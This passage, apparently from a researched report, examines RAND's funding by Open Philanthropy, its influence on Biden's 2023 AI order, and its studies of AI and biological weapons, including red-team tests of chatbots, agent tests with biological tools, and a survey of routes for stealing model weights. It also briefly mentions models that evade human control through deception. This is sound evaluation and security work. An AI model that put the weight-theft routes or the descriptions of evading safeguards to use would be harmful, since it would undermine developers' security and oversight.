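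Open Philanthropy let Jason Matheny, RAND's president, decide how to spend the money. A donor making a discretionary gift has less control over any single study than a government agency has under a contract, so the donor's main decision is whom to trust. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, explains that Open Philanthropy admired Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET in 2019 had also depended on him.

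Matheny used the April 2023 gift to start the training programme, which offers fellowships, and the research fund, which pays for studies no client has ordered. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the graduate school and the China centre among the uses of the October gift, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* repeats the list for May 2025. The $6 million went to the Technology and Security Policy Center, which Jeff Alstott directed. Like Matheny, Alstott had worked at IARPA and then in the Biden White House.

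Since October 2025 this work has continued in the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which builds on Alstott's centre and RAND's Meselson Center for biosecurity. Its subjects include the security of frontier models, the use of AI in biology, the supply of compute and electricity, and "mirror life", hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. The same division includes the China centre and another on the geopolitics of AGI, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). RAND therefore studies rivalry with China and catastrophic risk in the same division, and one donor has funded work on both.

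The gifts are small compared with RAND's budget. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, published about a year after Matheny took charge, put RAND's annual revenue at more than $350 million and its staff at nearly 2,000. Even if RAND spent the $26 million from 2023 in a single year, it would equal about 7 per cent of annual revenue.

RAND has grown since then. *How We're Funded* gives revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. Federal agencies provided about $334 million (71 per cent). Contributions came to $59.2 million and foundation grants to $32.2 million, together 19 per cent. The two latest gifts in the table total $8.5 million, less than 2 per cent of the year's revenue. RAND's donor list for 2025 includes Coefficient Giving, which gave through another charity, and Jaan Tallinn. RAND does not publish what each donor gave, so the safety camp's share of the $59.2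 million could be considerably larger than those two gifts.

RAND's total revenue is also a poor measure of how much the gifts mattered to its AI work, because it includes money for unrelated research, such as a study of hospitals for the health department. RAND acknowledges that donors support much of the research at its AI centre and that the centre itself initiates much of it. A donor who provides a few per cent of RAND's income can therefore provide a large part of its funding for AI research.

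### Fellows in Congress and a recorded meeting

Politico published its first long account of the network on 13 October 2023, while officials were finishing the order. The article focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows.

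More than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

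Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called this a conflict of interest, because the fellows might help write laws affecting companies with links to their funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI, and does not choose which offices they join. However, in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as considering candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity" and not requiring any particular worldview.

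The article also described an email that Alstott sent on 19 April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND. He attached a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He told the recipients that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted discretion because the plan was unfinished. His general position was not secret, since Matheny publicly called for licensing that same month, as FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported.

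In December, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of Biden's order. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which other RAND employees expressed concern about RAND's work on AI. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism after taking Open Philanthropy's money, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with Bordelon. The recording is good evidence of unease inside RAND, but the employees who worried about a donor's influence may not have seen that influence themselves.

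### Questions from Congress

The White House had assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, to establish an AI Safety Institute. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told the House Science Committee that the agency planned to fund safety research at two outside groups. They did not describe any competition for the money. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

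Six members of the committee, from both parties, complained in a letter to NIST on 14 December that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence for their claims. They did not say which groups NIST had chosen, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cites two anonymous sources who said RAND was one. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as research that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST answered that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. The members' complaint about procedure was reasonable whatever one thinks of RAND, since a competition would have let reviewers compare its methods with those of other applicants.

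Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went much further in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that RAND had played an outsized part in drafting the order, especially section 4, on safety and security. He linked RAND to Anthropic, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and Horizon, on whose board Matheny sat. He also accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media, citing RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for misinformation research. Cruz gave Matheny two weeks to explain RAND's role, name the staff involved and list its relevant federal contracts. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

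Parts of the letter are wrong or overstated. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that the order would determine what content Americans can see. The order's section on synthetic content calls for reports on how to label and detect such material and for guidance on labelling the government's own publications, but it gives no agency the power to remove anyone's speech.

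### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

Cruz's most specific claim was that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) sets out the recommendations on a single page, while the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages in the Federal Register. The order took up most of Alstott's subjects but weakened most of his requirements.

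| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Made owners report clusters, and called for rules under which cloud companies would report and identify foreign customers |
| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations against theft | Made developers above the same threshold report what protection they had |
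| Have independent assessors review those models before, during and after training, with power to hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report the results of safety tests |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Created none in section 4 |
| Make companies that sell synthetic DNA, and the machines that produce it, check their customers | Encouraged sellers to screen customers, and required federally funded researchers to use sellers that did |
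| Require screening of synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Used the same funding condition, without setting a length |

The closest match is the compute threshold. Alstott suggested special duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, which he described as several times more than any earlier system. The order used the same number for its reporting duty until the Commerce Department could define a better test. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

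The order was much more lenient on clusters than Alstott's proposal. He proposed reporting for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that would take about 160,000 of Nvidia's A100s, which each do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 50,000 H100s, which are about three times as fast. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and a company that trained a model that way would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

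The largest difference is over who may stop a dangerous model. Alstott compared the independent assessments he proposed to the aviation regulator's review of rocket launches, and said that developers could be made to wait until they had fixed a model's problems. The order required no outside assessor and let no official block a release. It also did not include the licensing that Alstott and Matheny had been recommending since April. A company with poor security could have complied with the reporting duty simply by disclosing that to the government.

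The order also created no general safe harbour for sharing problems. The nearest provision, in section 8, was for a voluntary programme to record clinical errors caused by AI in healthcare. The order went beyond Alstott's six points by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Cruz's claim is therefore about right if "captures" means that the order covered the same subjects, although it left out the safe harbour. The claim is wrong if he meant that Biden adopted RAND's proposals. The shared subjects are also weaker evidence of RAND's influence than they look, because CSET notes that biosecurity experts had recommended mandatory DNA screening for decades, and the health department had published a voluntary version in 2010. The shared figure of 10²⁶ is stronger evidence, but it does not show who proposed it first. Alstott might have given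 the number to the White House or learned it from officials while advising on their draft.

### What RAND says it did

People's accounts of the drafting are better evidence, and they agree that RAND helped but differ on how much. According to Cruz's letter, which draws on Politico, Matheny openly admitted days before Biden signed the order that RAND had assisted with it. A RAND spokesperson then described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4.

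In 2025 RAND gave another account, in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. A spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, while RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. This does not necessarily contradict Matheny's earlier admission, which concerned RAND as an institution. The spokesperson's description of the researchers' work is harder to reconcile with the claim that RAND supplied substantial drafts. However much text RAND supplied, Matheny ran the organisation and controlled the gifts, so he would share responsibility for its influence on the order even if he wrote none of it.

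On this evidence, RAND did influence section 4, and RAND acknowledges this in milder terms. Helping officials draft policy is ordinary work for a think tank, and RAND would presumably help any administration that asked. Bordelon also thought it fairly common for people to move from the White House to a think tank that advises it. Critics were worried instead that the advice might reflect a donor's beliefs.

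### What became of the order

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. He signed a replacement called *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

DNA screening has survived in part. The Biden White House published a framework for it in April 2024 that covered benchtop machines as well as suppliers. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

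Federal oversight of frontier models also returned in a different form. Trump's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) provides for classified tests of how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to them under a voluntary framework, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Biden's order required companies to report based on compute, whereas Trump's invites them to cooperate based on their models' abilities. Abilities are harder to test than compute is to measure, but an ability test does not become outdated as training gets more efficient.

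RAND has adjusted too. Its spokesperson told Fox News that much of its analysis now concerns parts of Trump's AI plan, including model evaluations, secure data centres and energy, and that Matheny wants to help the administration advance American interests. RAND earns 71 per cent of its revenue from federal agencies, so it has good reason to stay useful to whoever is in office.

### Whether donors steered RAND

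The charge of donor capture is that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's conclusions. Nobody has produced an instruction from the foundation or identified a finding that RAND altered to please it. RAND says that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and that the 2023 gifts did not affect its AI recommendations.

The timing partly supports RAND. Matheny and Alstott were both promoting licensing in April 2023, the month of the first gift, so the money probably did not give them the idea. The October gift of $10.5 million came too late to pay for more than the last days of work on the order. Matheny's interest in effective altruism goes back further. In a 2017 speech at one of the movement's conferences, he encouraged members to take government jobs and said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. Open Philanthropy seems to have given money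 to people who already agreed with it.

Choosing such people is a form of influence that RAND's guidelines cannot prevent. As Bordelon understood it, the foundation attaches few conditions beyond "Here's the area we'd like you to focus on." He also said that its money makes people in Washington reluctant to criticise it on the record. This reluctance would be hard to measure because no count includes the people who stay silent.

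The most direct allegation of pressure concerns the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, not RAND. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, the biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell said that managers there pushed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. In the same piece, the centre denied that its work was directed at existential threats and said it had studied large biological dangers long before the foundation's first grant in 2016. Connell's account shows how a donor could shape research without asking for anything.

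Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended most of the AI gifts to RAND, and Matheny, who spent the money, both had duties to Anthropic, a company that federal AI rules would affect. In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. RAND said that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that he had no financial interest. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board in October 2023, also without a financial interest, according to Open Philanthropy.

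Matheny and Alstott, though, supported licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". This disagreement makes it unlikely that RAND was simply passing on the company's wishes. It doesn't excuse the overlapping posts, since a conflict of interest warrants scrutiny even when nobody acts on it.

RAND shows its independence more clearly when it publishes results that its donor would find inconvenient, as it did in a 2024 study of AI and biological weapons.

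### Whether catastrophe crowded out present harms

Ethics-camp researchers feared policymakers in Washington would give their limited attention to the wrong problem. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, said the focus on existential danger would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies and to neglect of bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest.

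Some lawmakers noticed the imbalance in who came to see them. Representative Ted Lieu said that very few groups with technology money asked him to regulate facial recognition because of its biases. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the funding for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". These are impressions, but both men were in a position to know, and Hanson does not belong to the ethics camp.

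RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that worrying about catastrophe does not mean dismissing other research. He added that before COVID, people had called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative. Both replies are fair, but neither addresses Venkatasubramanian's point that Congress has too little time for everything.

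RAND clearly influenced the order, which still addressed present harms and contained much of what the ethics camp had been asking for. It told agencies to prevent discrimination in public benefits, asked for a report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing, and called for guidance on hiring, tenant screening and workplace surveillance. Its eight principles included workers' rights, equity, consumer protection and privacy. The safety camp's central fear also appeared in the order, whose definition of the most closely watched models covered those that could evade human control through deception.

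The two sets of provisions differed in force. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government. On housing and credit, the order "encouraged" some regulators to consider using their powers, and much of the rest was guidance, plans and meetings. A new duty was less necessary there because civil rights and consumer laws already applied to automated decisions, while no law required anyone to report a training run. Still, a critic could reasonably say that the order created a new obligation to address a danger that might come, but mostly promised better enforcement for harms that had already happened.

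The order therefore doesn't support the strong claim that talk of catastrophe drove present harms out of federal policy. An executive order can run to 36 pages and give every faction a section, but a senator's office may have only one person working on AI, so present harms may be easier to crowd out in Congress. If that person is a fellow paid by Horizon, their interests could affect which problems the senator hears about.

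### Opposite complaints from the same facts

Critics on the left and right cite the same grants, fellows and ties to Anthropic, and both warn that regulation would favor the leading AI companies. Raji said that licensing would entrench them because few others could afford to comply. Cruz wrote that Biden's order would protect "powerful and established AI companies". Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones that build less dangerous systems. That is plausible for a threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations, which no model had reached in 2023, but it would become less plausible as ordinary training runs grew.

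They disagree about what the government should do instead. Raji and Venkatasubramanian want rules on discrimination, privacy and other harms that companies are causing now. Cruz called NIST's safety standards "woke" and regarded the order as an attack on innovation and free speech. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, later claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide campaign of fear (Fortune, 2025). As evidence he cited polls in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap may have many causes, and to support his claim Sacks would need to show that American opinion had moved with the foundation's spending.

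People on each side also disagree among themselves. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who has testified to Congress on AI, defended the effective altruists as sincere and credited them with foresight. He dismissed much of the argument about racial bias in facial recognition as a distraction, which is nearly the opposite of Raji's complaint.

RAND's work on misinformation shows how much the accusations differ. Cruz saw the contracts with Homeland Security as proof that RAND had joined a campaign of censorship. But misinformation is one of the present harms that Raji feared Washington would neglect, and RAND was studying it for the government before Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts.

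## RAND's studies of AI and biological weapons

In January 2024, three months after President Biden signed his order on AI, RAND reported that chatbots had not helped mock terrorists plan biological attacks. The finding was awkward for Jason Matheny, who had been calling for licensing of advanced AI, and for Open Philanthropy, which had paid for work on AI and biosecurity at RAND. In 2025 two other RAND researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. AI models had improved by then, but the researchers had also used a very different test.

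### The red-team study

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) used red teams of researchers posing as attackers to test whether a language model would help a terrorist more than the internet already does. They recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and divided them into 15 teams of three. Each team planned an attack for one of four imaginary clients: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for an adversary's campaign.

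The main comparison used 12 of the teams. For each client, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed language models, A or B. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. They could not use the dark web, printed material or non-English sources.

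Eight judges, four specialists in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone at first, then met for two days to debate their differences before giving final scores. Mouton and colleagues multiplied each plan's biology and security scores and took the square root. This method penalises lopsided plans, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, less than the 3 it would get with 3 on both.

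| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points worse than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. No plan came close to 7, the lowest score the judges considered satisfactory. The models may have helped so little because of problems recorded in the chat logs. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. Model B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers.

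Three extra teams showed how much a team's members affected its score. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Both had a model, but their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. The third team, made up of language-model experts, got the highest score, 5.24, which Mouton and colleagues attributed mainly to its diligent reading of published research. But that team started late, and the judges did not discuss its plan at the meeting where they lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

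### What 12 teams can detect

The teams' scores varied far more than access to a model could explain. Even the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so one unusually good or bad team could shift the average noticeably. The published scores give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The study is therefore good evidence against a two-point improvement in the plans, but it could easily have missed a half-point one.

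Mouton and colleagues say much the same. They calculated that their sample could detect a change of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. That figure looks low, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, which suggests about twenty times as many.

The result embarrassed people who had expected alarming findings, including some at RAND. RAND had written in a newsletter about its preliminary report that models "can produce concerning outputs that could assist in planning a biological attack", but left open whether these outputs went beyond what was already online. The final report found that such outputs generally mirrored information on the internet.

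RAND's study also gave little support to people who had expected no danger. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quotes the conclusion RAND announced in January, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The study doesn't support a claim that strong, and Mouton and colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They tested planning, not laboratory work, and used only models with their safeguards on. They also didn't measure how far the models fell short, so the next generation could have closed the gap or still been far from it.

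### A graver conclusion in 2025

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long dialogues with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without using teams or a judges' meeting. The topic was a demanding virology procedure, which they chose as a stand-in for work on other viruses. They found the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

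In their June 2025 draft, Brent and McKelvey mainly challenged the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words, such as a technician's sense that a culture looks wrong. If making a weapon depends on it, a chatbot that only supplies text can't help much. They argued that existing safety assessments relied on this assumption and so underestimated the danger. As the University of Virginia commentary *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they break this supposedly wordless skill into separate abilities, such as choosing between methods or working out why a step failed, and argue that a model can give advice on each.

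Brent and McKelvey's leading example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training, learned from the internet, and kept notes on how he dealt with problems. They think his chemistry was harder than much routine laboratory work with viruses.

The case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work from text. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Breivik did not use a language model, and it is only one success. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Many groups had access to libraries then, and later to the internet, so something other than a shortage of written instructions must have stopped most of them, whether lack of skill, fear of getting caught or lack of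 interest.

### Better models or a different test

Both results could be true of the same model because the studies measured different things. The 2024 study measured whether people did better with a model than with the internet alone, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model's instructions were correct. A model could give correct instructions and still make no difference in the 2024 study if the internet-only teams could find the same material online.

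For that reason, most of the difference between the two conclusions probably comes from the change of test. The exact share is unknown because nobody repeated the red-team exercise with the 2024 models or put the 2023 models through Brent and McKelvey's dialogues. But the argument about tacit knowledge doesn't depend on a new generation of models, because it changes what counts as dangerous help. Nor did RAND hold a single view in 2024 that it later abandoned. The two studies had different researchers, and McKelvey had already co-written *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a comment in *Nature*.

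A later RAND study distinguishes better between the two explanations. In February 2026, Brady, Lee and colleagues asked eight models to design DNA that a benchtop machine could make. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) reports that models older than OpenAI's GPT-5 consistently overlooked one necessary step, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including expert review. Since the task and scoring were the same for every model, the improvement came from the models.

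ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) notes that every model, even the older ones, produced coherent designs in some attempts. A harmless design by o3, one of the older models, worked in a laboratory, where bacteria carrying it glowed green. The newer models' main advantage was reliability, which matters a great deal to a user who can't spot mistakes.

RAND's review of biology tests for AI supports the same conclusion. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that researchers no longer learn anything new about the models from many test questions. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risks. Models have clearly become better at biology since 2023, but none of these later RAND tests measured what a person could do with a model's help.

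### Rating the biological tools

Biosecurity researchers worry about biological tools as well as chatbots. These tools are AI models trained on biological data, which scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that tools that could speed up the discovery of drugs and vaccines could also help an attacker.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. They surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and analyzed 57 of the most capable in detail. They rated 13 red, meaning a high priority for reducing risk, and 15 amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The ratings reflect what a tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it is and how easily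 people can get it. RAND reported that many of the most worrying tools are fully open source, so an attacker can easily download them.

The researchers picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the figure of 13 out of 57 can't be applied to biological tools in general. A red rating is a judgement about a tool's potential, not a finding that anyone has misused it or that a beginner could operate it. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. This avoids giving attackers a list of tools to seek out, but it prevents outside scientists from checking whether the ratings are sensible.

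The index also captures only one moment in a fast-changing field. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a replacement that RAND is now building and will update continuously. RAND will publish summaries and give trusted government users the detailed assessments. A calculator will let developers estimate the risk of their own tool before release, although RAND says a good result will not certify that the tool is safe.

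### Canary

In October 2024 RAND and METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received money for a joint project called Canary. The Audacious Project, a donor group based at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for it. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which leaves about $21 million. RAND concentrates on what people might do with a model, including biological attacks, and METR on what a model might do when it acts on its own.

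The project aims to make it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to go through rigorous safety tests before release, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024). In RAND's *Canary*, Matheny called it RAND's first project to assess frontier systems while companies are still developing them.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026), the most informative result from RAND so far, connected chatbots with the specialised tools covered by the index. These tools normally take expertise to run, which keeps beginners from using them. An AI agent (a language model that can browse the web, run software and carry out a series of steps) might supply that expertise.

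Lee and colleagues tested seven models as agents. Many answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the same kind of question was set in a realistic research scenario. The agents could operate two actual tools, but most could not do so consistently, and they often failed because of ordinary data-handling errors. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues concluded that agents could lower the expertise barrier and that their design abilities deserve closer testing.

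Models whose makers keep the weights private often refused the riskier requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to guard. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that one of them, GLM-5.1, was the most successful at RAND's tasks. This exposes a weakness in Canary's plan, because testing before release can lead a company to add safeguards, but the company can't recall a model that people have already copied.

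In 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Such evaluations are close to what Canary promised, but they depend on developers agreeing to give outsiders early access.

### The doubters and their answer

Some doubts about AI and biological weapons concern whether people can turn a model's text into laboratory work. The best evidence for these doubts comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled work with a virus. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

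Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit on that measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the team that ran the trial, adds that the group with models did better on 16 of the 17 steps. This suggests a real advantage, but doing better on most steps is of little use to an attacker who can't complete the whole process.

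The trial also makes high scores on written tests less alarming. In April 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but its results on tasks it had to carry out were less conclusive. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that models quickly reach the top of such tests, even ones designed to capture practical skill, and that nobody can be certain what this implies about real attacks.

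People who take the danger seriously reply that a false alarm would waste companies' and governments' money on safeguards, while wrongly reporting safety could lead to a pandemic. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) therefore argues that waiting for certainty can do harm that critics rarely count. This reasoning justifies cheap precautions, such as testing models before release, even when the evidence is weak. It supports expensive ones less well, because almost any restriction looks worthwhile if one imagines a large enough disaster and never estimates its probability.

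### Defence research or the safety agenda

RAND studied weapons of mass destruction long before it took money from Open Philanthropy. Mouton and colleagues cite Herman Kahn, RAND's nuclear strategist of the 1950s, to justify investigating dire possibilities. But both camps fear biological weapons, so the choice of subject doesn't show whose agenda the research follows. Who initiated the research, which attackers it considers and what it recommends are better evidence.

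Some of RAND's AI research does look like defence work by all three tests. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) set out what the Department of War needs to know about AI and weapons of mass destruction. They consider states as well as terrorists, discuss competition with China, and want research that will strengthen deterrence and help American forces make better decisions. RAND's plans to protect essential workers with respirators and clean air also belong to this tradition, since these defences work whether or not an attacker used AI.

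The studies of chatbots and biological tools fit the safety camp better. Gifts and RAND's own income paid for the red-team exercise. RAND chose the question for the 2026 test of AI agents, and the donors included Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn. The attackers in the red-team exercise were non-state groups, though two of the four served the interests of a state or political ally. RAND usually recommends tests and safeguards for AI models, many of them American, and safety researchers ask AI companies for the same measures. The studies don't cover the camp's fear of losing control of AI, because a person intends the harm in every case.

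The donors seem to influence only the choice of subject. The more worrying 2025 paper came after Canary's funding, which might look suspicious. But Lee and colleagues used money from Canary's donors and reported unreliable agents and frequent refusals along with the new abilities.

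## RAND on stolen models, extinction and loss of control

RAND's biological studies assume that a person is misusing an AI model. RAND has also studied how a thief might copy a model, whether an AI system could wipe out humanity, and what governments should do if people can no longer stop one. The last two subjects are distinctive concerns of the safety camp, so RAND's work on them is the best test of whether it became a safety institution.

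### Protecting model weights

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but producing 750 words with it cost an estimated half a cent or less. Someone who steals a model's weights therefore gets a trained model for almost nothing, and can run it without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes the security needed to prevent such a theft.

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They drew on the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password. Others involve a bribed engineer, a spy who applies for a job, a compromised supplier, or signals that leak from a machine's electronics.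 An attacker can also train a new model on the old one's answers. The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover.

Attackers have already used most of these methods on other targets. Those who breached LastPass, a password manager, got in through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

The experts then rated how feasible each method was for five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight methods were probably infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates but feasible for state hackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. RAND defined a security level to match each kind of attacker.

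| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder, and two independent layers of security |
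| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are very large. If the hardware let out one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, giving defenders time to notice. Some experts thought this protection extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would severely hinder legitimate use. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most.

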